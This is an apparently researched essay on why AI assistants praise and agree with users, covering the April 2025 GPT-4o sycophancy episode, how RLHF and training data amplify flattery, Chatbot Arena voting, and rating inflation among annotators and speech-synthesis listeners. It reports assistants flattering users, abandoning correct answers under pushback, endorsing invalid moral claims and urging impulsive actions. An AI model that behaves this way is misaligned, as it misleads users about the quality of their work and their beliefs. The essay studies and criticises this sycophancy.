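The audit also seems to contradict Feedback Forensics. On ChatGPT's website, Kirgis and colleagues found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o, whereas Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-5-Chat complimented users more. Both could be right, because an assistant can compliment ordinary questions more often while becoming more careful with someone who appears delusional. The two teams also used different versions of GPT-4o. Findeis and colleagues used the November 2024 version, while Kirgis and colleagues used the one running in ChatGPT at the time of their audit. If GPT-4o became more flattering in between, GPT-5 could be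 more complimentary than the earlier version and less sycophantic than the later one. Praise from the most widely used assistant would then have risen and fallen, which a series with only one version of GPT-4o could not show.

Downloadable models would allow a cleaner test, because a company cannot alter copies that people already have. Researchers could run SyPr's fixed cases on such models from each year since 2023 and have one judge assess all the responses. For ChatGPT, they would need saved conversations, such as those in WildChat, a public collection of about a million. They would also have to allow for changes in what people ask, since a user who adds "What do you think?" tends to get more praise.

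## Why assistants praise, and what has held the praise back

Employers and teachers give generous ratings partly to avoid guilt, complaints or poor course evaluations. An assistant faces none of these when it calls a business plan weak, but training can make it act as though it did. If users or annotators score flattering answers higher, training makes such answers more common.

The closest human parallel to an assistant whose users rate it after it assesses their work is a professor whose students evaluate the course. Harvard's course evaluations showed that the resulting incentive to be generous need not be strong.

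### From a rater's preference to an assistant's praise

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out how a bias among raters becomes a habit in the assistant. They study agreement with users' false beliefs, but their main formula holds for any trait of an answer, including praise.

The process starts when annotators compare a flattering answer with a plain one. Suppose they choose the flattering one 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula then gives flattering answers a reward score about 0.41 higher, the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4. Training next shifts the assistant toward answers with higher scores. In its idealised form,

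new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(*β* × score)

where *β* measures how hard the developer optimises for the score. Suppose the assistant originally flatters in 20% of its replies, and that all flattering replies get one score and all plain replies another. Training multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.5 to the power *β*. If *β* is 1, flattery rises to 27% of replies, and if *β* is 5, to 65%. Had annotators chosen the plain answer 60% of the time instead, flattery would have fallen to 3% at the higher setting. A mild preference can therefore produce a strong habit in either direction.

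This explains a high level of praise better than a rising one. With the same annotators and the same *β*, flattery rises once and stops. It could keep rising if developers optimised harder each year, or if each model learned from the previous one. The second is plausible because OpenAI first trains its models on sample answers written by people or by existing models. If a second model started from the first one's 27% and was trained the same way with *β* at 1, it would reach 36%, and a third would reach 46%, even with the same annotators. Recent models show no such steady climb, so either this effect is weak or developers have corrected for it.

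Shapira and colleagues also measured how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with the reward models. Agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing replies had scored higher on average and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts.

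Corrections therefore scored higher on most of the questions. But factual questions may be the easy case, because a reward model can learn to recognise a correct answer, and there is no comparable way to settle whether a poem is good.

Annotators may prefer agreement because they find it kinder or because they share the user's mistake. If the second reason matters, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it. If it is right, developers have a reason to assign prompt writing and judging to different people.

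### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The GPT-4o episode is informative because thumbs feedback always comes from the person who wrote the prompt. OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update on 24 April and finished the next day. It combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One of the changes added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal.

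OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A small change in weights can switch training from discouraging flattery to encouraging it. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.6 lower than a plain one on the primary signal and 0.9 higher on thumbs feedback (invented values). If the primary signal has 70% of the weight and thumbs feedback has 30%, the flattering reply scores 0.15 lower overall, but at equal weights it scores 0.15 higher.

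According to OpenAI, the model not only complimented users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The standard tests before launch had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. The company went ahead because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

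By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The episode shows why a rating is a poor check on a model trained to earn that rating. OpenAI's trial with users measured thumbs feedback, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to attract thumbs-up would probably do well on thumbs feedback whether or not its answers had improved. The testers' impressions were the closest thing to an independent check, and OpenAI overruled them.

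It is uncertain how much of the flattery came from thumbs feedback. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, attributes the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the fuller account, OpenAI attributes it to several changes and calls this an early assessment. OpenAI also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither statement includes a figure for how much praise increased.

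### What voters and annotators reward

Public rankings give developers another reason to please raters. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes, so a model that voters like gets free publicity. Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model on 5 April 2025, but Chatbot Arena had a different, experimental version around that time. Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the prompts that the arena version had answered and compared the two sets of answers.

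The arena version complimented users far more, with a strength of 0.92, so it gave the greater compliment in at least 92% of pairs. It was also longer (0.97), used more bold and italic text (0.96) and sounded more enthusiastic (0.95). One would expect these differences if Meta had tuned it to win votes, but the comparison cannot establish Meta's intention or show which of these traits attracted voters.

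Earlier votes suggest that compliments had little appeal. Findeis and colleagues measured how closely votes tracked each trait in 10,000 arena conversations from June to August 2024. The strength was 0.17 for structured formatting and 0.16 for length, but only 0.04 for agreeing with the user and 0.02 for complimenting the user's question. Developers who wanted votes would apparently have gained more by adding headings than by adding praise.

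However, the figure for compliments is low partly because few pairs differed in them, whereas most differed in length. The team's other figures, which also cover MultiPref, a dataset of judgements by expert and non-expert annotators, show how people chose when the answers did differ:

| Answer with more of this trait | Arena: pairs that differed | Arena: voters chose it | MultiPref: pairs that differed | MultiPref: annotators chose it |
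|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | 71% | 62% | 47% | 75% |
| Length | 96% | 58% | 96% | 68% |
| Agreement with the user | 11% | 66% | 4% | 52% |
| Compliments on the question | 17% | 57% | 14% | 74% |

When two arena answers differed in compliments, voters chose the more complimentary one about as often as they chose the longer of two answers. The more agreeable answer won more often than the better formatted one. MultiPref's annotators chose the more complimentary answer about three times in four. These are correlations, and complimentary answers may also have been longer or more helpful. Still, the tiny overall figure for compliments is a poor guide to what a model could gain by complimenting nearly everyone, as the arena version of Maverick did.

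None of this shows whether the agreement or the compliments were deserved. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, addressed that problem for agreement. An AI grader judged whether each claim a user made was sound and how far each answer validated it. The grader's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched people's on about 92% of test items. The researchers then subtracted the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was less validating from the share in which it was more so:

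| Kind of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Impossible to verify, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

(Differences in percentage points. HH-RLHF is an Anthropic dataset judged by crowd workers, and Community Alignment has annotators in five countries.)

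The two rows about users' own actions and work come closest to praise. In all three datasets, people favoured validation more when the user's claim was sound, so their preference for praise is partly a preference for deserved praise. Arena voters were a worrying exception on moral questions, where they strongly favoured answers that endorsed invalid claims. Vennemeyer and colleagues also found that assistants praised excessively most often in moral reasoning.

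Annotators in the Community Alignment project showed almost no preference for validation. The project was designed to study diverse values, so the difference may come from its instructions or questions as much as from the annotators. Either way, developers can influence the incentive to validate by how they collect judgements. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on any of these datasets, but they warn that a model trained on data where agreement is mostly deserved might still learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

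### Where in training the habit appears

Sycophancy can also grow without any person preferring it. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo-3-7B, an open model with published training data, factual questions that it could answer correctly, then had the user object. The model abandoned 12% of its correct answers after the training stage in which it learned to imitate sample answers, and 32% after the next stage, in which it learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

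No person chose between the answers in those pairs. In nearly half of them, the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected answer from a very small one, Qwen3-0.6B, on the assumption that the larger model writes better. The larger model also gave in to objections 22.5 times as often. OLMo learned this tendency even though the data contained no clear example of it. Training on these pairs alone produced a 35% rate of giving in, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels cut that rate to 0.6%.

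A model can therefore inherit a habit from the models that wrote its training data, which makes it more plausible that praise could pass from one generation to the next. But the effect depends on where the pairs come from. Tülu-3-8B's developers drew pairs from many models and had an AI judge choose between the answers, and its rate fell slightly at the same stage. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate more than doubled.

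In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families to find where sycophancy begins in training. Models trained only to predict text already shifted toward an answer that the user suggested in the question, and they gave more weight to a professor's suggestion than to an unreliable stranger's. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", these early versions mostly kept their correct answers, especially those they held firmly. Every later version that the researchers could compare with its original gave way more often.

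In the Tülu-3 family, the tendency to drop a correct answer was strongest after the imitation stage, and training on preferences reduced it, so human preferences cannot be the whole cause. In OLMo-2, the tendency grew at every stage. These tests did not measure praise, which may change differently during training.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compared a tuned model's internal activity with patterns linked to several kinds of sycophancy, and found it closer to conflict avoidance than to approval-seeking. If the same holds for other models, assistants may give praise more to avoid an argument than to win approval.

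AI judges can also push models towards sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write marking schemes for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but the scheme for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The team trained a small Llama model on 20 such schemes and on 20 opposites. After 1,000 training steps, the models rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for the opposites and 37.9% under a neutral judge.

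The gap was small, at about three points, but it appeared for all 20 values and had grown from 0.3 points at step 10. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions. The experiment therefore shows a way sycophancy can enter training, but not how common it is.

Agreement can also increase after training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by placing a short profile of the user before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points. Increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. This was a stress test, since the profiles were synthetic and sat directly before the question. But if praise behaves like agreement, it could grow as more assistants remember their users, even if the models and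 people's standards stay the same.

### What has held praise back

OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. It did not prevent the April update, because no launch test checked whether the model complied. OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a launch over a problem with a model's behaviour or personality, even if trial users liked the model. Even so, the later GPT-5-Chat complimented users' questions more than the November 2024 GPT-4o had.

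Tests that check only for gushing can miss praise. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that assistants mostly praise a user's answer or conclusion, and seldom the user's intelligence or effort. "A strong, nuanced answer" sounds like an assessment, so a general measure of emotional tone may not count it as flattery. A rule against telling users that they are brilliant would not prevent most of this praise.

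Users restrain companies too, though less reliably. OpenAI acknowledged that sycophantic conversations "can be uncomfortable, unsettling, and cause distress", and it drew on user feedback in deciding to withdraw the update. Yet users in the trial had seemed to like the model. Both reactions make sense if people enjoy a flattering reply but tire of an assistant that flatters them every day. OpenAI similarly said that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, and it planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

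The differences between models show how far developers can limit sycophancy. When given no user profile, the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately in 0.18% to 47.88% of replies, with some Claude models near the low end. The models differ in ability as well as training, so developers' choices may not explain the whole range. Still, the range makes it hard to argue that an assistant sold to the public has to be highly sycophantic.

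A company can also lower its assistant's praise for every user at once, while no marketplace user can do the same to ratings. In the labour market that Filippas and colleagues studied, an employer who returned to the standards of 2007 would have harmed one worker and barely moved the average. Harvard's faculty could bring grades down, but only by acting together. OpenAI restored an earlier standard for all of ChatGPT in about a day. Assistants' praise is therefore more likely to rise in bursts and then fall than to climb for a decade as star ratings did. This does not apply to models that people have downloaded, because the developer cannot change their copies.

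A company with that power may not want to use it. Suppose a more flattering version raises use by 2% at once but then drives away 0.5% of users each month (invented figures). A one-month trial would show a gain of about 1.5%, but the gain would disappear after four months, and after a year use would be 4% lower. A company that relied on the trial would launch a version that it would have withdrawn after a longer trial. But if only 0.1% of users left each month, the gain would last for more than a year and a half, and a company that cared mainly about use would have little reason to remove the praise.

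A company may also keep praise because some of its users want it. After the April episode, OpenAI said that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users and that it would let people choose among several personalities. A company could keep its default restrained and still praise generously the users who choose that. Tests of the default alone would not detect this praise, even if more people chose it every year.

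## Do annotators rate AI answers more generously over time?

There is little evidence that paid annotators have become more generous toward AI answers. The closest evidence comes from people who rate synthetic speech and members of the public who vote on Chatbot Arena. Both groups have tended to judge the same system more harshly once better ones were available.

Annotators have little reason to mark generously out of sympathy, because a low mark hurts no one and they usually do not know which model wrote the answer. Quality control may influence them more. If a project checks whether annotators agree with one another, the safest mark is the one most colleagues would give. When most answers get a 4 out of 5, an annotator who is unsure has a reason to give a 4 as well.

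Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe checks of this kind in *HelpSteer2*, a paper on a dataset they built for the chipmaker Nvidia. At least three annotators rated each answer from 0 to 4. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more people rated the answer, and the team kept the three ratings that agreed most. The data vendor, Scale AI, also removed ratings from annotators who consistently disagreed with others. The vendor and the researchers discarded about half of all ratings.

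Suppose the first three annotators give an answer 4, 4 and 1, and two extra annotators give it 3 and 2. All five marks average 2.8, but a filter that keeps only the three closest marks raises the average to 3.67. The filter can also lower an average if the unusual marks are high. But when most marks are near the top of the scale, most unusual marks are low, so a project that introduces this filter would report higher averages even if its annotators rated answers the same way as before.

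If annotators wanted to agree with each other, their ratings would move closer together rather than rise. This might even slow inflation, since no annotator gains from being the first to rate more generously. Better models would also get more top ratings, but because their answers had improved, not because annotators had become more generous.

### Old speech systems, rated again

Speech synthesis offers a longer record than chatbots because researchers have kept the old recordings and ratings. Listeners typically hear a clip of computer-generated speech and rate it from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). The average of these absolute ratings is the mean opinion score.

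In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2021) asked new listeners to rate clips from systems that earlier listeners had rated. Most of the systems came from six Blizzard Challenges and three Voice Conversion Challenges, which are contests for systems that read text aloud and systems that make one person's speech sound like another's, respectively. The study also included some newer systems and recordings of real people, for a total of 187 sources of speech. Each of the 304 listeners rated one clip from every source.

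| Contest | Correlation between old and new scores | Typical change in a system's score |
|---|---|---|
| Blizzard 2008 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
| Blizzard 2009 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| Blizzard 2010 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Blizzard 2011 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Blizzard 2013 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Blizzard 2016 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Voice Conversion 2016 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Voice Conversion 2018 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Voice Conversion 2020 | 0.98 | 0.23 |

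The high correlations mean that systems kept nearly the same order within each contest, but their scores were much less stable. The last column gives the root mean square change in score, which for the 2018 contest was more than three-quarters of a point on a scale that spans four points. Because the changes are squared, this figure does not show whether the new scores were higher or lower.

Still, these figures fit poorly with a steady drift in standards. If listeners had become more generous or stricter by the same amount each year, the oldest scores would have changed most, but the 2008 scores changed less than half as much as the 2018 scores. An average shift cannot exceed the root mean square change, so the 2008 scores rose or fell by at most 0.33 points on average over more than a decade.

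Cooper and Yamagishi attribute the changes to context, because listeners now heard systems from all the contests together. The new listeners were also native Japanese speakers rating English speech, which may explain some of the change.

### How better systems lower old marks

Cooper and Yamagishi later tested the effect of context directly in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023). They ran four new tests, using only the top 93, 46, 23 and 11 of the 187 sources, and recruited 200 listeners, each for one test.

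In the original test, where listeners also heard much worse speech, nobody gave a 1 to any of the top 11 sources. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s. The score of the lowest-ranked of the 11 fell by 1.28 points, and the largest falls in the other three tests ranged from 0.89 to 1.11 points. Scores fell most for sources near the bottom of each test and rose slightly for some of the best.

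Listeners had stretched the scale to fit the range of quality they heard, a tendency known as range-equalizing bias. They stretched it only partly, since they still gave high marks more often than low ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of a system's mark depends on a fixed standard and 30% on where the system falls between the worst and best in the test. A system that deserves a 4 by the fixed standard gets a 4 when the test covers the whole scale. If it is the worst in a test of systems that deserve between 4 and 5, its relative position earns only a 1. Its mark falls to 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1, while the best system still gets a 5.

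The listeners in the new tests were native English speakers, who may be better than Japanese speakers at telling good English speech from very good, and this could also have spread out the ratings somewhat. But native English speakers rated both the test of 11 sources and the test of 23, and the same system lost 1.28 points in the first and only 0.89 in the second. At least some of the fall therefore seems to come from the narrower range.

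In an earlier re-test that Cooper and Yamagishi describe, three systems from 2013 also scored a full point lower when listeners heard them alongside four modern ones, although their order did not change. Another system, Tacotron 2, scored 4.53 in 2018, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. Those studies used different listeners and sentences, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the fall is consistent with better competitors lowering the scores of older systems.

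Annotators who see only the latest models' answers might give an average rating of 3.5 year after year while the answers steadily improve. Their standards would then be rising, but the average rating wouldn't show it.

### Stricter verdicts on unchanged chatbots

Votes on Chatbot Arena provide the best available test with AI answers. Visitors see answers from two unnamed models and can choose a winner, call a tie or vote that "both are bad". A vote of "both are bad" works like an absolute rating, because the visitor has to decide whether either answer is good enough. In symbols, a visitor rejects both answers when

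max(*q*A, *q*B) < *r*

where *q*A and *q*B are the qualities the visitor sees in the two answers and *r* is the lowest quality the visitor will accept. If visitors had become more generous, *r* would have fallen, and they would have rejected the same models less often.

The opposite happened. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only pairs of models whose versions had not changed. On average, 17.1% of these votes rejected both answers, and that share rose month by month in every comparison below:

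| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Same two models | 1.71 |
| Same two models, 2024 only | 1.91 |
| Same two models, easy English prompts with no follow-up | 1.30 |
| Same voter over at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter and same two models | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Fourteen pairs of models received many votes in both years. Voters rejected both answers more often in the second year for all fourteen pairs, and the average share of votes rejecting both rose from 15.5% to 23.3% in about five months. If the quality of the better answer follows a normal distribution, that corresponds to a rise in *r* of about 0.29 standard deviations.

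Comparisons were much steadier. When voters chose a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often in August as in January. Similarly, in the speech tests, the order of systems was more stable than their scores. The steady voting also makes it less likely that voters had become careless, since careless voters would have picked the weaker model more often.

The rise also appears when each voter's later votes are compared with their own earlier ones, so changes in who voted cannot explain all of it. Voters are identified by network address, though, which more than one person may share. People who started voting later were also harsher on their first vote, perhaps because they had already used better models elsewhere.

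Chen and colleagues argue that people adjust their standards as the whole field improves. Voters did not become harsher immediately after seeing a strong model, so any adjustment was probably gradual. But the quality of models on the site rose almost linearly, so its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that grew during those months.

The main problem is that voters asked the same models new questions over time, and the log does not contain the text of prompts or answers. When Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, length and several measures of difficulty, the monthly rise fell only slightly, from 1.71 to 1.57 points. Voters may still have learned to ask harder questions in ways that these measures miss. For prompts that recurred often, the estimated rise was 1.61 points, but there were too few votes to rule out chance.

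How an answer appears on the screen can also affect how people rate it. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government site similar to Chatbot Arena. When visitors watched an answer appear as the model wrote it, it won 57% of the votes that picked a winner. When the site showed the same text all at once, it won 29%, and voters more often called it superficial or incorrect. An unnoticed change in delivery could therefore be mistaken for a change in voters' standards. On Chatbot Arena, rejections still rose by 1.03 points a month within the short periods between changes to the page's code, so redesigns do not explain the whole trend.

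### Fewer rejections since 2024

Rising standards may explain why voters were no happier overall in August 2024 than in May 2023. Voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last, even though the models had improved. A typical model from the end of that period would have scored about 78% against a typical one from the beginning, counting a tie as half a win.

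Rejections have since fallen. According to AI Engineer's *What Do Models Still Suck At?* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Peter Gostev of Arena, voters on the site used to reject both answers in 17% to 20% of contests between its 25 strongest models. The share dropped to about 12% after OpenAI released o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, and to about 9% in the latest period. For difficult software questions, the share fell from 23.5% in spring 2024 to 13% in early 2026.

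The fall could mean that models improved faster than people's standards rose, that standards stopped rising, or that voters became more generous. The figures cannot separate these explanations because the models changed along with the votes. AI did improve over this period, which could explain the fall without any change in generosity, but voters may also have become more generous.

The questions changed too. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, reports a substantial increase in hard prompts and coding prompts. Harder questions would tend to raise the share of rejections, so this increase makes the later fall in that share more impressive.

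A change of rater also created a false trend in LMArena's data. The share of prompts labelled as tests of instruction following dropped sharply, largely because LMArena had replaced the AI model that assigned the labels with a more selective one. Someone who saw only the labels might have concluded that users had lost interest in such tasks.

LMArena's headline scores cannot be used to detect inflation, because they come from comparisons between answers. The site sets the scores' overall level by fixing one old model's score at 1,114.

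### What the annotation records show

Arena voters are volunteers who apply whatever standard they like, whereas paid annotators usually have written guidelines. For the first HelpSteer dataset, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023, *HELPSTEER*) gave about 200 annotators a definition of each score, worked examples and a test on 35 sample answers. Such training should make standards steadier, but the guidelines can change between projects.

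The ratings in HelpSteer and its successor, HelpSteer2, show how hard it is to compare projects. Both use a scale from 0 to 4:

| Quality rated | Average, HelpSteer (2023) | Average, HelpSteer2 (2024) | Standard deviation, HelpSteer | Standard deviation, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.79 | 2.87 | 0.98 | 1.27 |
| Correctness | 2.84 | 2.96 | 0.99 | 1.27 |
| Coherence | 3.30 | 3.64 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
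| Complexity | 1.44 | 1.70 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Verbosity | 1.53 | 2.00 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

(Complexity and verbosity describe an answer's style, so a higher mark is not necessarily better.)

The average coherence rating moved closer to the maximum, and the ratings became less spread out. The researchers attributed this to stronger models, which rarely write incoherently. The average helpfulness rating rose by only 0.08 points, and those ratings became more spread out.

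Such a small rise in helpfulness might mean that annotators had become stricter, if the answers were much better, but the two projects also differed in many other ways. Most HelpSteer2 prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, while HelpSteer focused on business tasks, often with long documents attached. One model wrote all the HelpSteer answers, whereas several models and some people wrote those in HelpSteer2, and that difference could by itself have widened the spread.

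The rating method also changed. HelpSteer's annotators rated each answer independently, while HelpSteer2's rated two answers to the same prompt one after the other, so that a much better answer would get a much higher mark. With so many differences between the datasets, the averages provide no real evidence of inflation or of stricter standards.

Agreement between annotators can't replace an anchor, because agreement can improve while standards slip. HelpSteer has no agreement figure because only one person rated each answer. In HelpSteer2, agreement on helpfulness was 0.465 at first, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines and removed unreliable ratings, and to 0.791 after a final round of filtering. That rise doesn't rule out more generous ratings, because if every annotator started adding a point to every answer, they would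 still agree about as well as before.

Agreement on coherence was only 0.428, probably in part because ratings were bunched near the top of the scale. When nearly every answer gets a top mark, the few differences that remain are mostly matters of opinion.

### Comparisons collected over time

Meta collected a longer series of comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models in 2023, in 14 weekly batches. Annotators chose the better of two answers and said how much better it was, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. As the models improved, strong preferences became rarer.

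This apparent compression could have occurred without any change in the annotators. Meta drew the two answers from different versions of its own models, and two good answers are often harder to tell apart than two poor ones. Annotators might also have become more cautious. They did not mark individual answers, so the series cannot show whether annotators became more generous.

The trend does not continue in later data. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had annotators compare answers on a scale from −3 to 3, where the extremes mean that one answer is much better. Strong preferences were more common than in the 2024 HelpSteer2-Preference data, and the standard deviation rose from 1.72 to 1.95.

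The difference may come from how the work was organised. Annotators from Scale AI, who judged answers to English and coding prompts, most often called one answer "better". Annotators from another vendor, Translated, who judged answers to prompts in other languages, more often called one only "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained people to give firmer verdicts, or that the prompts in other languages were easier. If the choice of vendor can affect ratings that much, a company that switches vendors could easily mistake the shift in ratings for a change in the quality of its models.

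Agreement between annotators was 0.878 in the 2024 data and 0.890 in the 2025 data. Both figures were calculated after the researchers dropped the marks with the most disagreement, so they are weak evidence of how consistent the annotators were before that.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a project that repeatedly updated chat models already in use, gives a more recent example of change between batches. Reward models trained on earlier comparisons correctly predicted people's choices in later batches only 55% to 60% of the time, and only 50% to 55% when the comparisons came from live conversations. Guessing would be right half the time. Predictions for a new batch improved after the developers added it to the training data.

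*CharacterFlywheel* attributes the poor results in live conversations mainly to how varied such conversations are. The models and conversations had also changed, so the results don't establish that annotators' tastes had shifted. Even a shift in taste would be a change in which answers annotators preferred, not in how generously they rated them.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

Individual annotators are often inconsistent, which makes a drift in their standards harder to detect. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbots' answers. One annotator gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, though the reply was just a greeting and an offer of help.

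The researchers found 44 cases in which the same person scored the same answer at least 15 points apart, with an average gap of 35 points. They had looked for inconsistent cases, so these figures do not measure how often people contradict themselves. In a broader check of 683 pairs of identical or very similar exchanges, about 20% had gaps of at least 15 points.

Inconsistent marks don't necessarily inflate a large average, because the errors tend to cancel out if an annotator marks too high as often as too low. Ghafouri and colleagues also report how far the marks moved, but not in which direction. Their repeated cases could provide a small test of short-term drift if someone also included the consistent ones.

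Inconsistent annotators can still distort an average if they rate differently from the rest. In PluriHarms, a second dataset, people rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half did. Removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

According to the study's summary, this filtering shifted mean ratings by over 13 points, but 13.2 points is the gap between the two groups. If both groups supplied the same number of ratings, removing one would move the overall average by half that, or 6.6 points. The ratings also measure how harmful prompts are, not how good AI answers are. Still, a shift of that size would be large enough to look like inflation, or to hide it, even if no individual's standards changed.

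Working conditions might shift many annotators' judgments in the same direction at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress could change which answers annotators prefer. Agreement checks would miss such a change if everyone on a project were under the same stress. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but no measurements yet. They also note that available datasets do not reliably identify individual annotators, which makes it difficult to follow anyone over time.

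### The missing test

No known published series has had annotators rate the same AI answers again years later, so inflation among paid annotators remains untested. The closest example is *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024), a small re-test in which people again judged explanations for fact-checking verdicts from a 2020 study, with similar results. But the participants ranked the explanations against one another, so the results do not show whether people had become more generous.

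Evidence is also lacking for ordinary users. OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training GPT-4o, but no public record has emerged of how the share of thumbs-up ratings has changed over the years for a fixed set of answers, or even for a fixed model.

A study in which annotators rate old answers again could be small. If the ratings varied as much as the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 and were independent of each other, about 2,500 ratings in each period would give an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 points. HelpSteer2 alone contains more than 21,000 rated answers that annotators could rate again.

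The speech experiments suggest that an answer's marks would depend partly on the answers rated alongside it. If annotators in 2026 rated answers from 2023 alongside much better new ones, the contrast might lower the old answers' marks and hide real inflation. To avoid this, researchers could have one group rate the old answers only among others from 2023, and a second group rate them among current ones. If the first group's marks were higher than the original ones, that would point to inflation, and any gap between the two groups would measure the effect of the contrast.

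## How much information inflated ratings lose

Inflation does not always make marks less useful. If every teacher at a school announced that they were adding five points to every mark out of 100, and no mark went past 100, anyone could recover the original marks by subtracting five. People who missed the announcement would still rank that year's students in the right order, but they would think too highly of all of them.

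Inflation loses information when work of different quality gets the same mark at the top of the scale. It also loses information when people combine marks from different dates, or from raters who have inflated by different amounts, without knowing each mark's date or rater.

Compressing ratings into a narrower range loses less information if few of them reach the top score. If marks that used to run from 0 to 100 now run from 60 to 90 in the same order, a reader can stretch them out again. This stops working once raters round their marks, because work that used to earn 50 might now get the same mark as work that used to earn 58.

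### One rating, before and after inflation

Suppose half of the workers on a platform are good and half are poor. In the early years, good workers get 5 stars on 60% of their jobs and poor workers on 10%. Later, these rates rise to 98% and 80%, although nobody's work has changed.

Mutual information measures how much a mark reduces uncertainty about quality. Its unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If *p* is the chance that a worker is good, the uncertainty about that worker is

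*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This uncertainty is 1 when *p* is one half and 0 when the answer is certain. The mutual information is the uncertainty before seeing a mark minus the average uncertainty after seeing one.

Suppose 100 good workers and 100 poor ones each do one job. Before ratings inflate, 60 good workers and 10 poor ones get 5 stars, so a worker with 5 stars has about an 86% chance of being good. After ratings inflate, 98 good workers and 80 poor ones get 5 stars, and the chance falls to about 55%.

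| | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of jobs with 5 stars | 35% | 89% |
| Chance that the worker is good after 5 stars | 86% | 55% |
| Chance that the worker is good after a lower mark | 31% | 9% |
| Uncertainty left after 5 stars | 0.59 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Uncertainty left after a lower mark | 0.89 bits | 0.44 bits |
| Average uncertainty left | 0.79 bits | 0.93 bits |
| Information per rating | 0.21 bits | 0.07 bits |

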